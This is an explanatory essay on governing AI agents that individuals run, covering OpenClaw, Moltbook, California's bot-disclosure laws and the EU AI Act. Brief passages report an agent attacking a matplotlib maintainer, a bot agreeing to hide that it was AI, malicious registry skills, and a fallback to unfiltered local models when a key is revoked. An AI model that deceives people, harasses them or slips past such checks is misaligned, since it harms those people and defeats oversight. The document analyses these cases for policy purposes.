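# Governing autonomous AI agents that individuals run on public platforms

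## What individuals can deploy, and who can stop it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that reads text and writes a reply. One person, called the operator, can now install an agent on a home computer, give it accounts on public platforms, and leave it to post, comment, send email, shop or submit code. Platforms are online services where people hold accounts and deal with one another. The governance problem is who besides the operator can make such an agent follow rules or stop, and how.

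Automated accounts are much older than language models. A scripted bot follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as posting the forecast at seven or answering any comment that contains a certain word with a fixed reply. Its repetitiveness often reveals that it is automated. A basic chatbot can write new text for almost any situation, but it only responds when somebody types, and its replies stay in the chat window. An agent can write as freely as a chatbot and run unattended like a scripted bot. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes persistence as the main difference from a chatbot: the agent has its own workspace, files and memory, and it keeps running when nobody is talking to it.

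Companies run agents too, inside systems that their own engineers design. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, argues that existing frameworks such as the EU's AI Act broadly suit that setting, because there is an organisation with a boundary and somebody in charge at the centre. Agents that individuals run have no such centre. Their operators deploy them independently, on all sorts of hardware, and only shared protocols connect them. (Ruan's remedy, a sixteen-part scheme of institutions built on the sociology of Talcott Parsons, is a good deal more speculative than the diagnosis.)

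### How OpenClaw works

A language model alone only turns text into text. A program called a harness gives it memory, tools, a schedule and access to accounts. The best-known harness of 2026 is OpenClaw. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) traces it to November 2025, when the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built a WhatsApp message relay called ClawdBot as a weekend project. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised trademark concerns, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. According to Ruan, it has more than 2 million monthly users.

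The operator installs the Gateway, a single program that runs in the background on a laptop or a rented server. It connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, so the operator can text the agent like any other contact. Besides the Gateway, the operator needs five minutes and an API key from a company that sells access to a model, according to OpenClaw's overview. An API, or application programming interface, is the official channel through which a program reads from or writes to an online service. The key is a long password that identifies the customer to the service, and the service can price, limit or revoke it.

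When a message comes in, the Gateway sends it to the model together with the agent's character file, its recent context and a list of what it can do. The model replies either with text to send or with a request to use a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page. The Gateway carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model has nothing more to do. No human has to approve any of this. By OpenClaw's own account, command approvals and sandboxing (confining the agent's commands to a sealed-off part of the machine) are both off unless the operator turns them on.

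Much of what an agent can do on a particular website comes from skills. A skill is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, that explains in ordinary language how and when to use a tool or service, so anyone who can write instructions can write one. OpenClaw comes with a set of skills, which operators can override with their own skills of the same name, and operators share others through a public registry called ClawHub. Ruan counts more than 10,700 skills published on ClawHub, and 1,184 malicious ones in a single attack. OpenClaw's *Skills* advises treating other people's skills as untrusted code and reading them before use. ClawHub scans uploaded skills but lets people install one, with a warning, while its scan is pending.

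The heartbeat lets an agent act without a message from anyone. In the design described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the Gateway woke the model every 30 minutes by default and told it to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with a set code word, which the Gateway discarded. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a newer version that replaces the checklist with an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". Setup creates this job once, also with a 30-minute default interval, and the operator can edit or delete it. As shipped, the job reports to the owner in a private message. An agent that posts in public when it wakes does so because a skill or an instruction has added that step.

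Another text file, SOUL.md, sets the agent's character, and the Gateway loads it at the start of each session. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* tells the agent to have opinions, to be resourceful before asking, and to "check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for". The software does not enforce this last instruction, and the operator can delete it. The agent can also delete it if it has permission to edit the file, and the template invites the agent to make edits.

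In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the SOUL.md file affects an agent's behavior. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for agents, at about 400 sessions each, and changed one part of the set-up at a time. When only SOUL.md changed, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words, for an agent told to speak rarely, to 261, for one told to explain. When only the model changed, among five from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the average ranged from 92 to 216 words. This is thin evidence that SOUL.md generally matters more than the model, because there was only one agent per setting and length is about the easiest trait to steer. It does show that an operator can change an agent's behavior a great deal without changing the model. The team also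 barred its agents from editing their own SOUL.md files, having in mind the agent that turned on a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib.

The operator also picks the model, and can change it by editing a line in a settings file. It may be a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. OpenClaw can install and manage local models itself, the smallest of which runs on a machine with 8 GiB of memory. OpenClaw's *Local models* warns that local models lack the safety filters that hosted providers apply. An operator can also use a hosted model normally and keep a local one as a fallback, so that the agent switches to the local model whenever the hosted service returns an error. Revoking the operator's API key would presumably trigger the same switch.

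### Moltbook

The largest public display of such agents so far is Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, with topic communities, comment threads and votes, but only agents may post and people can only watch. Schlicht says his own OpenClaw agent wrote all of the site's code. On 10 March 2026, Facebook's parent company Meta announced that it had bought Moltbook and was hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr into its AI research division (Reuters, *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, 2026). An agent joins by installing a Moltbook skill, which adds a step to its heartbeat telling it to fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared archived copies of these files with 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days.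 When Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat file at the start of March, daily posting halved. Suggestions, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until Moltbook added them to the checklist as explicit steps.

Estimates of Moltbook's population differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because some count registered agents and others count active ones. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours of launch. Weidener and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 people owned them all, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had not limited the rate of sign-ups, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Ruan cites a study that counted 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700 (12%) were active during the study period. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 agents that had posted at least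 once by 9 March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 185,000 active agents and over 4 million posts. The active counts are the better measure, because registration was free and a registered agent might have no running software behind it.

Registering an agent takes one call to Moltbook's API and no login. A human then claims the agent by confirming an email address and posting on X (formerly Twitter), but neither the email address nor the X account has to carry its owner's real name. The link between agent and owner was also insecure in the early weeks, because a data breach in February exposed the API keys of about 1.5 million agents, and anyone who holds an agent's key can post as that agent. Wilson and colleagues report more than 200,000 human-verified agents as of May 2026.

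### The parties behind a single comment

When an agent comments on a stranger's post on an ordinary platform for humans, up to six parties are involved, from the model's developer to the person who reads the comment. Each can affect what happens in a different way.

The model developer, the company or group that trained the model, decides what the model tends to refuse and whether to publish its parameters. If it publishes them, it can control other people's copies only through the licence, which it can't enforce against anyone it can't find.

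The model provider runs a model on its own servers and sells access under its own terms. Anthropic and OpenAI each develop and provide their own models, while an open-weight model may have many providers that had no part in training it. The provider is well placed to monitor an agent because every request passes through its servers, and it can close the customer's account. It sees less of what happens to the text afterwards. When the operator runs the model at home, there is no outside provider.

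The harness author writes the program that turns the model into an agent. For OpenClaw, that is now the OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit funded by donations, with OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon among its partners. The Foundation chooses the defaults and moderates ClawHub. It doesn't sell or host anything, so it has no customer accounts to suspend. By default, an installed copy contacts the Foundation only to check for a newer version, and the operator can turn that check off. The licence lets anyone alter the code, so operators could remove any restriction the Foundation wrote into it. They could also switch to another harness, such as Hermes Agent from the company Nous Research.

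The operator writes the instructions, supplies the accounts and can stop the agent by closing the Gateway. Much of the law and most contracts in this field try to influence the operator, directly or through someone else. Some operators dictate each post, while others learn days later what their agent has been doing.

The platform controls the account that posts the comment. Its terms of service are a contract with everyone who uses it. The platform, or a community on it, may also have a bot policy that sets which automated accounts may run and how their operators must label them. If the agent posts through the platform's API, the platform can see that a program is posting and which key it used. An agent can instead use browser automation, for which OpenClaw has a tool, to load the website's ordinary pages and fill in the comment box as a person would. An agent that works this way uses no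 API key, so the platform has to infer from its behaviour that a program is posting.

The person on the receiving end of an agent's actions has the fewest ways to stop it. They can ignore its comments, block the account, report it or complain to an authority. Whether they think to do any of this may depend on disclosure, which means being told that the agent is not human.

### What a control needs in order to work

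The controls along this chain depend on one or more of three abilities: detecting that an account is automated, identifying who runs it, and cutting off the agent's access to something it needs, such as a model, a key or an account. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. On Moltbook, detection is trivial in principle because every account is supposed to be an agent, yet 1.5 million registrations provided very little information about who was behind them. A platform may correctly identify an account as automated and close it, but the same operator can open another an hour later. A platform may also know an operator's name and have no technical way to keep the agent out.

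| Control | Who applies it | Detect | Identify | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's terms | Model provider | Must spot the misuse in traffic on its own servers | Needs a reliable customer record to keep a banned operator from returning | Revokes the key; has a hold only while the agent uses that provider |
| API access | Platform | Comes with the key, if the agent uses the API at all | As good as the checks made when issuing keys | Limits, prices or revokes the key |
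| Bot policy | Platform or community | Essential, unless the operator declares the agent | Needed where the policy demands a responsible person | Blocks or restricts the account |
| Terms of service | Platform, and courts at its request | Needed to find the breach | Needed to sue, but not to close an account | Closes the account or obtains a court order |
| Disclosure law | Regulator, prosecutor or court | Somebody must notice the unmarked agent | Essential, since a penalty must fall on someone | Not required; the law relies on the threat of a penalty |

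Several newer schemes try to give platforms abilities they lack. Human verification checks that a person is present behind an account, and it need not reveal who. It helps a platform detect agents by confirming which accounts have a person behind them and treating the rest as suspect. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, designed so that the platform does not learn the holder's identity. A platform could use it to limit each person to one or a few accounts without collecting names. An agent credential is a digital proof that ties an agent's actions to a registered agent, company or operator, so that a platform can tell whose agent sent a request and hold that party to the rules.

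## California's bot disclosure law

In 2018, California became the first US state to pass a bot disclosure law, SB 1001. The bill, by State Senator Bob Hertzberg, is usually called the BOT Act (for "Bolstering Online Transparency"). It took effect on 1 July 2019 as sections 17940 to 17943 of the state's Business and Professions Code, and the legislature has not amended it since.

The law's supporters had fake followers in mind. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis for an April hearing, describes Devumi, a company that sold Twitter followers to more than 200,000 customers from a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts. It also describes bots that posted in bulk about the 2016 presidential election. Such bots mostly ran on scripts, so any deceptive message was written by the person who wrote the script. The law's wording is a poor fit for agents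 that compose their own messages.

### What the law forbids

A prosecutor has to prove every part of the prohibition in section 17941. The enacted version, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2018), treats an online account as a bot if it is automated and "all or substantially all" of what it does and posts is "not the result of a person". The test applies to the account, whatever software is behind it, so an account probably isn't a bot if its operator writes half the posts and leaves the other half to an agent. An operator might argue that everything an agent posts is the result of a person, since a person wrote its instructions. A court would probably reject that argument, because somebody set up every bot and the definition would then cover nothing. The argument is much stronger for an operator who approves each post.

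The law applies only when a bot communicates or interacts online with someone in California. Only the recipient's location matters, so on paper the law covers an operator in Ohio or Austria. "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website or application. A forum comment clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether an email from an agent to one person does.

Next comes intent. The operator must intend to mislead the recipient about the account's artificial identity. With a scripted bot, the script is good evidence of that. But suppose an operator tells an agent to be friendly and drum up interest in some art prints, and the agent invents a human life story that the operator reads for the first time a week later. The intent that counts is the operator's, and here there may be none. (Another California law, AB 316, restricts the defence that an AI system acted on its own, but a prosecutor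 would still have to prove the intent.)

An operator violates the law only if they hide the bot "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". This requirement narrows the law considerably. An undisclosed bot that gives a product's true price and features, for example, seems to be lawful. The text leaves open whether a false human identity can itself count as deception about content, as it might in a product review, where the reader cares whether anyone has used the product. Devumi's followers are also hard to classify, because an account that only follows people communicates hardly any content.

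Finally, the law applies only if the deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction or to influence a vote in an election.

An operator who meets all of these conditions can avoid liability by disclosing that the account is a bot. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* requires the disclosure to be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. The disclosure need not name the operator. An operator can use a labelled bot to lie about what it is selling without breaking this law, but California's general ban on false advertising still applies.

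### The threshold of 10 million visitors

California's BOT Act has no minimum website size, so an agent that poses as a human salesman can break it even on a hobby forum or a small social network. Summaries often wrongly state that the Act applies only on websites with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* includes that figure in the definition of "online platform", but the prohibition in section 17941 uses the term "online", which has a separate definition with no minimum size.

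The term "online platform" matters only in section 17942(c), which exempts "service providers of online platforms", such as web hosts, from the chapter's duties. The law firm Perkins Coie also reads the threshold as applying only to that exemption.

The bill's drafts, collected in *SB 1001* (2018) by the news organisation CalMatters, support the same reading. Early versions imposed duties on platforms above a threshold of 50 million visitors. Legislators deleted the threshold in May 2018 and the duties in June. The June draft defined a bot as an automated account "on an online platform", so a threshold at that point would have limited the whole law. On 24 August legislators added a threshold of 10 million and, in the same set of amendments, removed "on an online platform" from the definition of a bot. They probably made the two changes together on purpose. The California Assembly Committee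 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, mistakenly quotes the superseded June definition as existing law.

### Three invented agents

Suppose people in California read forum posts by three AI agents, each run by a different operator. Each operator has given the agent's account a human name and photograph and told the agent never to admit to being software. The first agent sells hiking boots and claims to have walked 500 miles in them. The second poses as a retired projectionist and argues about films. The third accuses a named schoolteacher of stealing from a charity, and its operator knows the accusation is false.

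| Element | Boot seller | Film arguer | Accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deals with people in California online | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator intends it to pass as human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator aims to deceive about content | Yes, the 500 miles | Doubtful | Yes, the theft |
| Aims at a sale or a vote | Sale | Neither | Neither |
| Breaks the BOT Act | Yes | No | No |

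Small changes in the facts can determine whether the law applies to these agents. The boot-selling agent is probably outside the law if it drops the 500-mile claim and makes only accurate remarks about waterproofing, even though readers still think they are hearing from a hiker. The agent that argues about films can run for years and deny being a bot when asked without breaking the law. The law could apply if its operator were a studio using false claims to sell tickets.

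The accuser is the most troubling of the three because it does the most harm to an individual, and the BOT Act gives that person no remedy. The teacher might sue for defamation if she could find out whom to sue. If she later ran for the school board and the operator kept the agent active to turn voters against her, the same false post would violate the Act.

### Who can enforce it

The BOT Act contains no penalty and gives a deceived person no right to sue under it. It is enforced through the Unfair Competition Law, a general California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's Attorney General can use that statute to seek up to $2,500 per violation and equitable remedies such as an order to stop (Perkins Coie, 2019).

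District attorneys and some city and county lawyers can also bring cases under the Unfair Competition Law. A private person can sue only after losing money or property, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A Californian who bought the boots could therefore seek an injunction and a refund, but a voter fooled by a bot could not sue without such a loss.

The Unfair Competition Law is also difficult to apply to elections, because it covers business practices and an individual who runs an agent to influence a school board race is not obviously in business. The law automatically covers violations of the false advertising chapter, but the BOT Act is in a different chapter. The election half of the BOT Act's prohibition may therefore have no clear penalty when the offender is a private individual.

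Enforcers would also have to identify the bot's operator. California doesn't require anyone to register a bot or keep a record of who runs it, and the disclosure can be anonymous. Investigators would have to get a name from the platform or the model provider, and might find only an email address. An operator abroad would be even harder to reach. In 2018 the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the state Justice Department tens of thousands of dollars, which would pay for very few contested cases.

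### How the bill shrank in 2018

SB 1001 began in February 2018 as a bill about returning wine to sellers. Hertzberg replaced the whole text on 14 March. The new version forbade using a bot to deal with Californians on any subject with intent to mislead and without clear disclosure. It defined a bot as any machine or program that a reasonable person could not tell from a human.

Platforms with 50 million or more monthly US visitors would have had to let users report suspected bots, investigate each report within 72 hours, decide whether to label or remove the bot, and send regular reports to the Attorney General.

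In April legislators added a presumption that anyone who used a bot without disclosing it intended to mislead. For agents this would have been the most important provision, because an operator who did not disclose the agent and later claimed not to know what it had posted would have begun with the presumption against them. The May version reversed this, so that disclosure counted in the operator's favour and failing to disclose no longer counted against anyone.

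The June amendments removed the platform duties and limited the bill to bots used to deceive people about content in order to influence a sale or a vote. After the August changes, the bill passed the Assembly by 64 votes to 14 and the Senate by 32 to 7, and the governor signed it on 28 September. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association opposed it to the end, objecting that it burdened websites "while failing to stop bad actors", although the June amendments had already removed the burdens they meant.

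### The free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was also on the final list of opponents. It based its argument on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects the free speech of a person who speaks through a bot, though the bot itself has no rights. According to CalMatters, the EFF pointed to bots that people use for poetry, political speech, parody and satire, including bots made to poke fun at people who can't resist arguing. Requiring every bot to carry a label would burden all of these uses in order to catch fraudulent bots, and the label may ruin a satirical bot's joke.

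In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo also doubted that a blanket rule would fit the harms. They worried that a labelling rule could unmask anonymous speakers, whom American law has long protected, because the only sure way for a person accused of being an unlabelled bot to disprove it is to reveal their identity. Under the March 2018 text this would have happened routinely, because large platforms had 72 hours to rule on each reported account and would have had to label or remove it if its owner couldn't satisfy them.

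The June amendments addressed much of this. They removed the platform duties, so the question of whether an account is human arises only when a prosecutor or a private claimant brings a case. They also limited the law to deceptive selling and electioneering, bringing it closer to regulating fraud, which the First Amendment protects less. An Assembly analysis judged the narrowed bill more likely to survive in court, though it still called the regulation of political speech "precarious". The narrowed bill no longer covered the agent that argues about films or the one that makes accusations.

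By 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee was defending a much broader rule in its analysis of AB 410, which CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) reprints. The EFF had argued in a letter that an across-the-board disclosure requirement serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. The committee replied that a scripted bot's message is plainly a human's, whereas nobody chose the words that a learned model generates, and often nobody could have predicted them.

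The committee cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts, in support. She suggested that technology may weaken the connection between what a system does and a human's protected right to speak. The committee added that a disclosure rule applies regardless of content. A bot may discuss any topic as long as people know it is a bot, and courts review such rules more leniently than bans. The committee also argued that people have a strong interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine wherever they might mistake one for a person.

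This is a reasonable argument, but it rests partly on one justice's remarks in a case that was not about bots. The committee also conceded that some people shape an AI's output so closely that it expresses their own views, and that where to draw the line would depend on the facts of each case. For an OpenClaw agent, many of those facts would be in SOUL.md, the file that sets its character. An operator who fills the file with personal opinions and has the agent argue for them has a decent claim to be the speaker, and a much stronger one than an operator who keeps the default file and checks on the agent at the weekend.

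The committee's argument also fits poorly with the current BOT Act, which requires intent to mislead. The less involved an operator is in what an agent says, the weaker the free-speech objection to regulating the agent's words, but the harder it is to prove that the operator intended to mislead anyone. The Act is therefore least likely to cover the agents that California could regulate with the least risk of a free-speech challenge.

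### AB 410, the broader bill that failed

AB 410, which Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced in February 2025, would have dealt with this by making operators responsible for how their bots behave. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person, answered truthfully if the person asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about being a bot. The duty did not depend on intent or on the subject of the conversation, so the boot seller, the film arguer and the accuser would all have broken it.

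An earlier draft of the bill placed the duties on the bot itself, and the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy complained that part of the wording seemed to treat AI as a kind of person. Committee amendments in April put the duties on the person using the bot. They also limited the bill to autonomous bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, which excluded cartoon characters in video games. The amended bill expressly allowed public prosecutors to seek an injunction or $1,000 per violation. That is less than the $2,500 available under the Unfair Competition Law, but it would have applied to someone who was not running a business.

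Oakland Privacy had also defended anonymity, arguing that whistleblowers might one day use bots to publish what they know. It preferred to keep the 2018 law's focus on deceptive bots and perhaps extend it to other kinds of deception. The group dropped its opposition at the April hearing.

It is less clear how an individual could have complied. In a public thread, each reader may first see the agent at a different comment, so the operator would have to label every comment or use an account label that appears beside each one. The committee thought the opening disclosure was simple because a chatbot can begin with a set message or carry a banner, which works in a private chat.

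Truthful answers are harder to guarantee. The committee described a customer service bot from the company Bland AI that had instructions to disclose that it was AI. In tests by the magazine *WIRED*, it agreed to hide this from a patient who might feel uncomfortable. The committee proposed automated red teaming, in which software generates many hostile prompts to find those that make a chatbot misbehave. A company can do that before a launch, but a person running an agent on a laptop would probably only add an instruction to SOUL.md, and would still be liable for $1,000 each time the model ignored it.

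The committee also accepted that "bad actors likely would not disclose", but it hoped that labels from everyone else would make people more alert to bots in general. People who are used to seeing labels might just as easily trust an unlabelled account more, and the committee offered no evidence either way.

The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0 in July, with Microsoft among the supporters and no known opposition. The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for cost. The committee's analysis listed unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts, while the Department of Justice expected no significant impact from this bill alone. On 29 August the committee held the bill, preventing a vote by the full Senate. CalMatters lists no action after that. The two-year session ended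 on 30 November 2026, and bills still in committee died then.

### The narrower laws that passed

Also in 2025, the legislature passed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, programs that people talk to for company. Whoever runs one must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. According to the privacy group EPIC, stricter duties apply when the user is known to be a minor, including a notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human, with encouragement to take a break. SB 243 also lets users sue, which the BOT Act does not directly allow.

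AB 1609, which became law on 28 September 2026, forbids large private businesses from representing a customer service chatbot as human and requires a clear disclosure wherever a reasonable customer is likely to be misled (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and they do not have to prove intent. Penalties are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. When a customer asks for a human, the business must also make a good faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or to offer an appointment within one business day.

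An early draft of AB 1609 applied its disclosure rule to anyone running a customer service chatbot available to Californians. The final law applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue. A person whose agent answers buyers' questions for a one-person online shop therefore remains under the BOT Act, and a prosecutor must still prove every element of a violation.

Both laws use much the same test as AB 410, which is whether a reasonable person would be misled, but they apply it where an identifiable business usually runs a service that people have chosen to use. A company with half a billion dollars in revenue is easy to find and penalize. AB 410 would have extended the test to individuals whose agents approach strangers, the part of the problem that California has not addressed.

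SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, comes closer to covering those individuals, though only in their dealings with government. The bill grew out of a 2025 campaign against a plan to phase out gas appliances in Southern California. The regional air quality agency, whose board normally received a handful of comments on an agenda item, received more than 20,000 that appeared to be AI-generated, and the board dropped the plan. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the comments.

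The law adds a ban, in section 8319 of the Government Code, on knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person has appeared before a public agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. It also excludes AI systems and autonomous agents from the meaning of "person" in the state's main public records, open meetings and rulemaking laws. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), people may still use agents for their own dealings with government if the volume and frequency are roughly what an ordinary person could manage.

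SB 1159 adds a bot rule but does not require operators to label AI-written messages. An operator may have an agent write and send a comment to the city council under the operator's own name without mentioning AI. An operator whose agent sends a thousand comments under other people's names violates section 8319 if a prosecutor can show that the operator knew, though the section itself sets no penalty. If the agent instead sends a thousand records requests under the operator's real name, it impersonates nobody, but the operator loses the protection for ordinary use and the agency has grounds to argue that no "person" made the requests.

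Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it put up barriers to public participation without doing much about fraud. They have a point about detection. SB 1159 allows agencies to check submissions with the kind of tool that an earlier law, the AI Transparency Act, requires large AI developers to provide. According to the committee's analysis, those tools detect images, audio and video that the developer's own system made or altered, so they would not cover emails like the ones that flooded the air quality agency.

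## The EU AI Act's disclosure rule and the evidence on labels

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its main disclosure duty on whoever supplies the AI system, whereas California's BOT Act regulates the person who uses a bot. Article 50(1), which the European Commission's *Article 50* reproduces in its current form, requires "providers" to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The rule applies whatever the subject of the conversation and requires no proof of intent to deceive. It therefore covers an agent that poses as a retired projectionist and argues about films, which is lawful in California.

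The Act's definitions of "provider" and "deployer" matter a great deal for individuals. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. A model provider may or may not meet this definition. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless it does so "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Someone who runs an OpenClaw agent for a business is therefore a deployer, but someone who runs one for fun is not.

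Deployers have a much narrower duty under Article 50(4). They must disclose deep fakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that people would take for genuine. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect.

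### How the rule applies to agents

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list social media bots and coding agents among the systems that Article 50(1) covers. A provider often can't know in advance whom an agent will talk to. In that case, the provider should build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. One prominent notice before the first exchange with each new person is usually enough, and an email can carry an AI label at the top. The agent must also say it is an AI whenever somebody asks, much as California's failed AB 410 would have required.

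Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose the person it is acting for. This goes well beyond California's law, which accepts an anonymous label, and it would help anyone trying to find an agent's operator. But the recommendation has a weak basis in the Act, because Article 50(1) only requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

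A provider can leave out the notice when it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission reads this exception strictly, requiring that almost no doubt remain. It isn't enough that most people know chatbots exist. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but generally not a chatbot open to the general public, including children and people who know little about AI. An agent that comments on an ordinary forum therefore needs a notice, even if its writing sounds robotic.

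### What took effect in August 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU had published amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed other parts of the AI Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Within Article 50, the omnibus delayed only the machine-readable marking duty, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August, whose providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duties to tell people about an AI system and to label deep fakes and public-interest text started on time.

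The guidelines arrived late. When the European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July, it said they would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. The page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in every official EU language except Romanian.

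National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. As in California, an authority would first have to find out who is behind an unlabelled agent.

### A hobbyist with an open-source agent

Suppose someone in Lyon installs OpenClaw on a home computer, connects it to an open-weight model on the same machine, and lets the agent comment on local politics under an invented human name. The person does this as a hobby and earns nothing from it.

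A hobbyist who runs an agent has no duties as a deployer under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes hobbyists, and Article 2(10) separately exempts them. The European Commission reads the exemption broadly. One of its examples is a person who makes deep fakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. Personal use therefore doesn't have to be private, and a hobbyist can keep the exemption even if their agent addresses thousands of strangers.

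The exemption ends when the operator regularly earns money from the activity, or runs the agent as part of a business or freelance work. Even then the duties are modest. A person who regularly sells hiking boots through an agent is a deployer, but doesn't have to label ordinary product descriptions because they don't count as text on matters of public interest. An AI-generated profile picture that passes for the seller's own face probably does need a label, because the European Commission treats a realistic image of a person who could plausibly exist as a possible deep fake.

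That leaves the provider's duty under Article 50(1), and it is unclear who, if anyone, owes it. The developer of the open-weight model probably doesn't, because Article 50 applies to AI systems and a model is one component of a system. The European Commission only encourages model developers to build in measures that would help.

The OpenClaw Foundation is a more plausible candidate. Article 2(12), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts free and open-source AI systems from the Act, but not any system "that falls under Article 5 or 50", so an open licence alone is no defence. The Foundation could argue instead that a harness without a model can't generate anything, and so is also just a component. It could add that putting a system on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whereas the Foundation is a non-profit that sells nothing. But people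 download OpenClaw as a personal assistant, it can install a local model itself, and some very large companies are partners in the project. A regulator could reasonably accept or reject the Foundation's arguments.

Even if the regulator won that argument, it wouldn't gain much control over the agent in Lyon. The Foundation could comply by having the software add a notice to outgoing messages and by telling the agent, in the default SOUL.md file, to disclose that it is an AI. The operator could remove both. The Commission holds providers responsible for a system as they supplied it, so the Foundation would probably not be at fault. Article 50(1) doesn't require users to leave a notice in place.

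The hobbyist might also be a provider. The definition of a provider includes natural persons, and putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". Article 2(10) exempts private people only from deployers' obligations. On a literal reading, a person who connects a harness to a model has developed an AI system and put it into service, and so has the duty under Article 50(1) even if the project is a hobby.

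This would be odd, because the Act would excuse hobbyists from the lighter duty but hold them to the heavier one. It also fits the Act's wording badly. Installing a program in five minutes is hardly developing an AI system, and an agent with an invented name doesn't run under its owner's "own name or trademark". The Commission's examples of own-use providers are companies and public bodies. The case for treating owners as providers is stronger if they write a harness from scratch or retrain the model. For an ordinary installation, probably nobody owes a duty that an authority could use to get this agent labelled.

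Other lawmakers have made the duty harder to avoid. China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to companies that offer AI generation, people who post the results, and platforms. A platform must check files for hidden marks and label a post as suspected AI content if it detects signs of generation, even if the poster declared nothing. The EU encourages platforms to preserve and support labels but does not require it. Maine's 2025 chatbot law applies to anyone who uses a chatbot in trade or commerce in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. It would cover a one-person boot shop, even without proof of intent, but not the agent in Lyon. Utah, by contrast, generally requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI only when a consumer clearly asks.

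### What labels do for readers

All of these laws are based on the assumption that labels protect people. Labels could do that by informing readers, making them harder to influence, or letting them avoid AI accounts. Researchers have tested the first two far more than the third.

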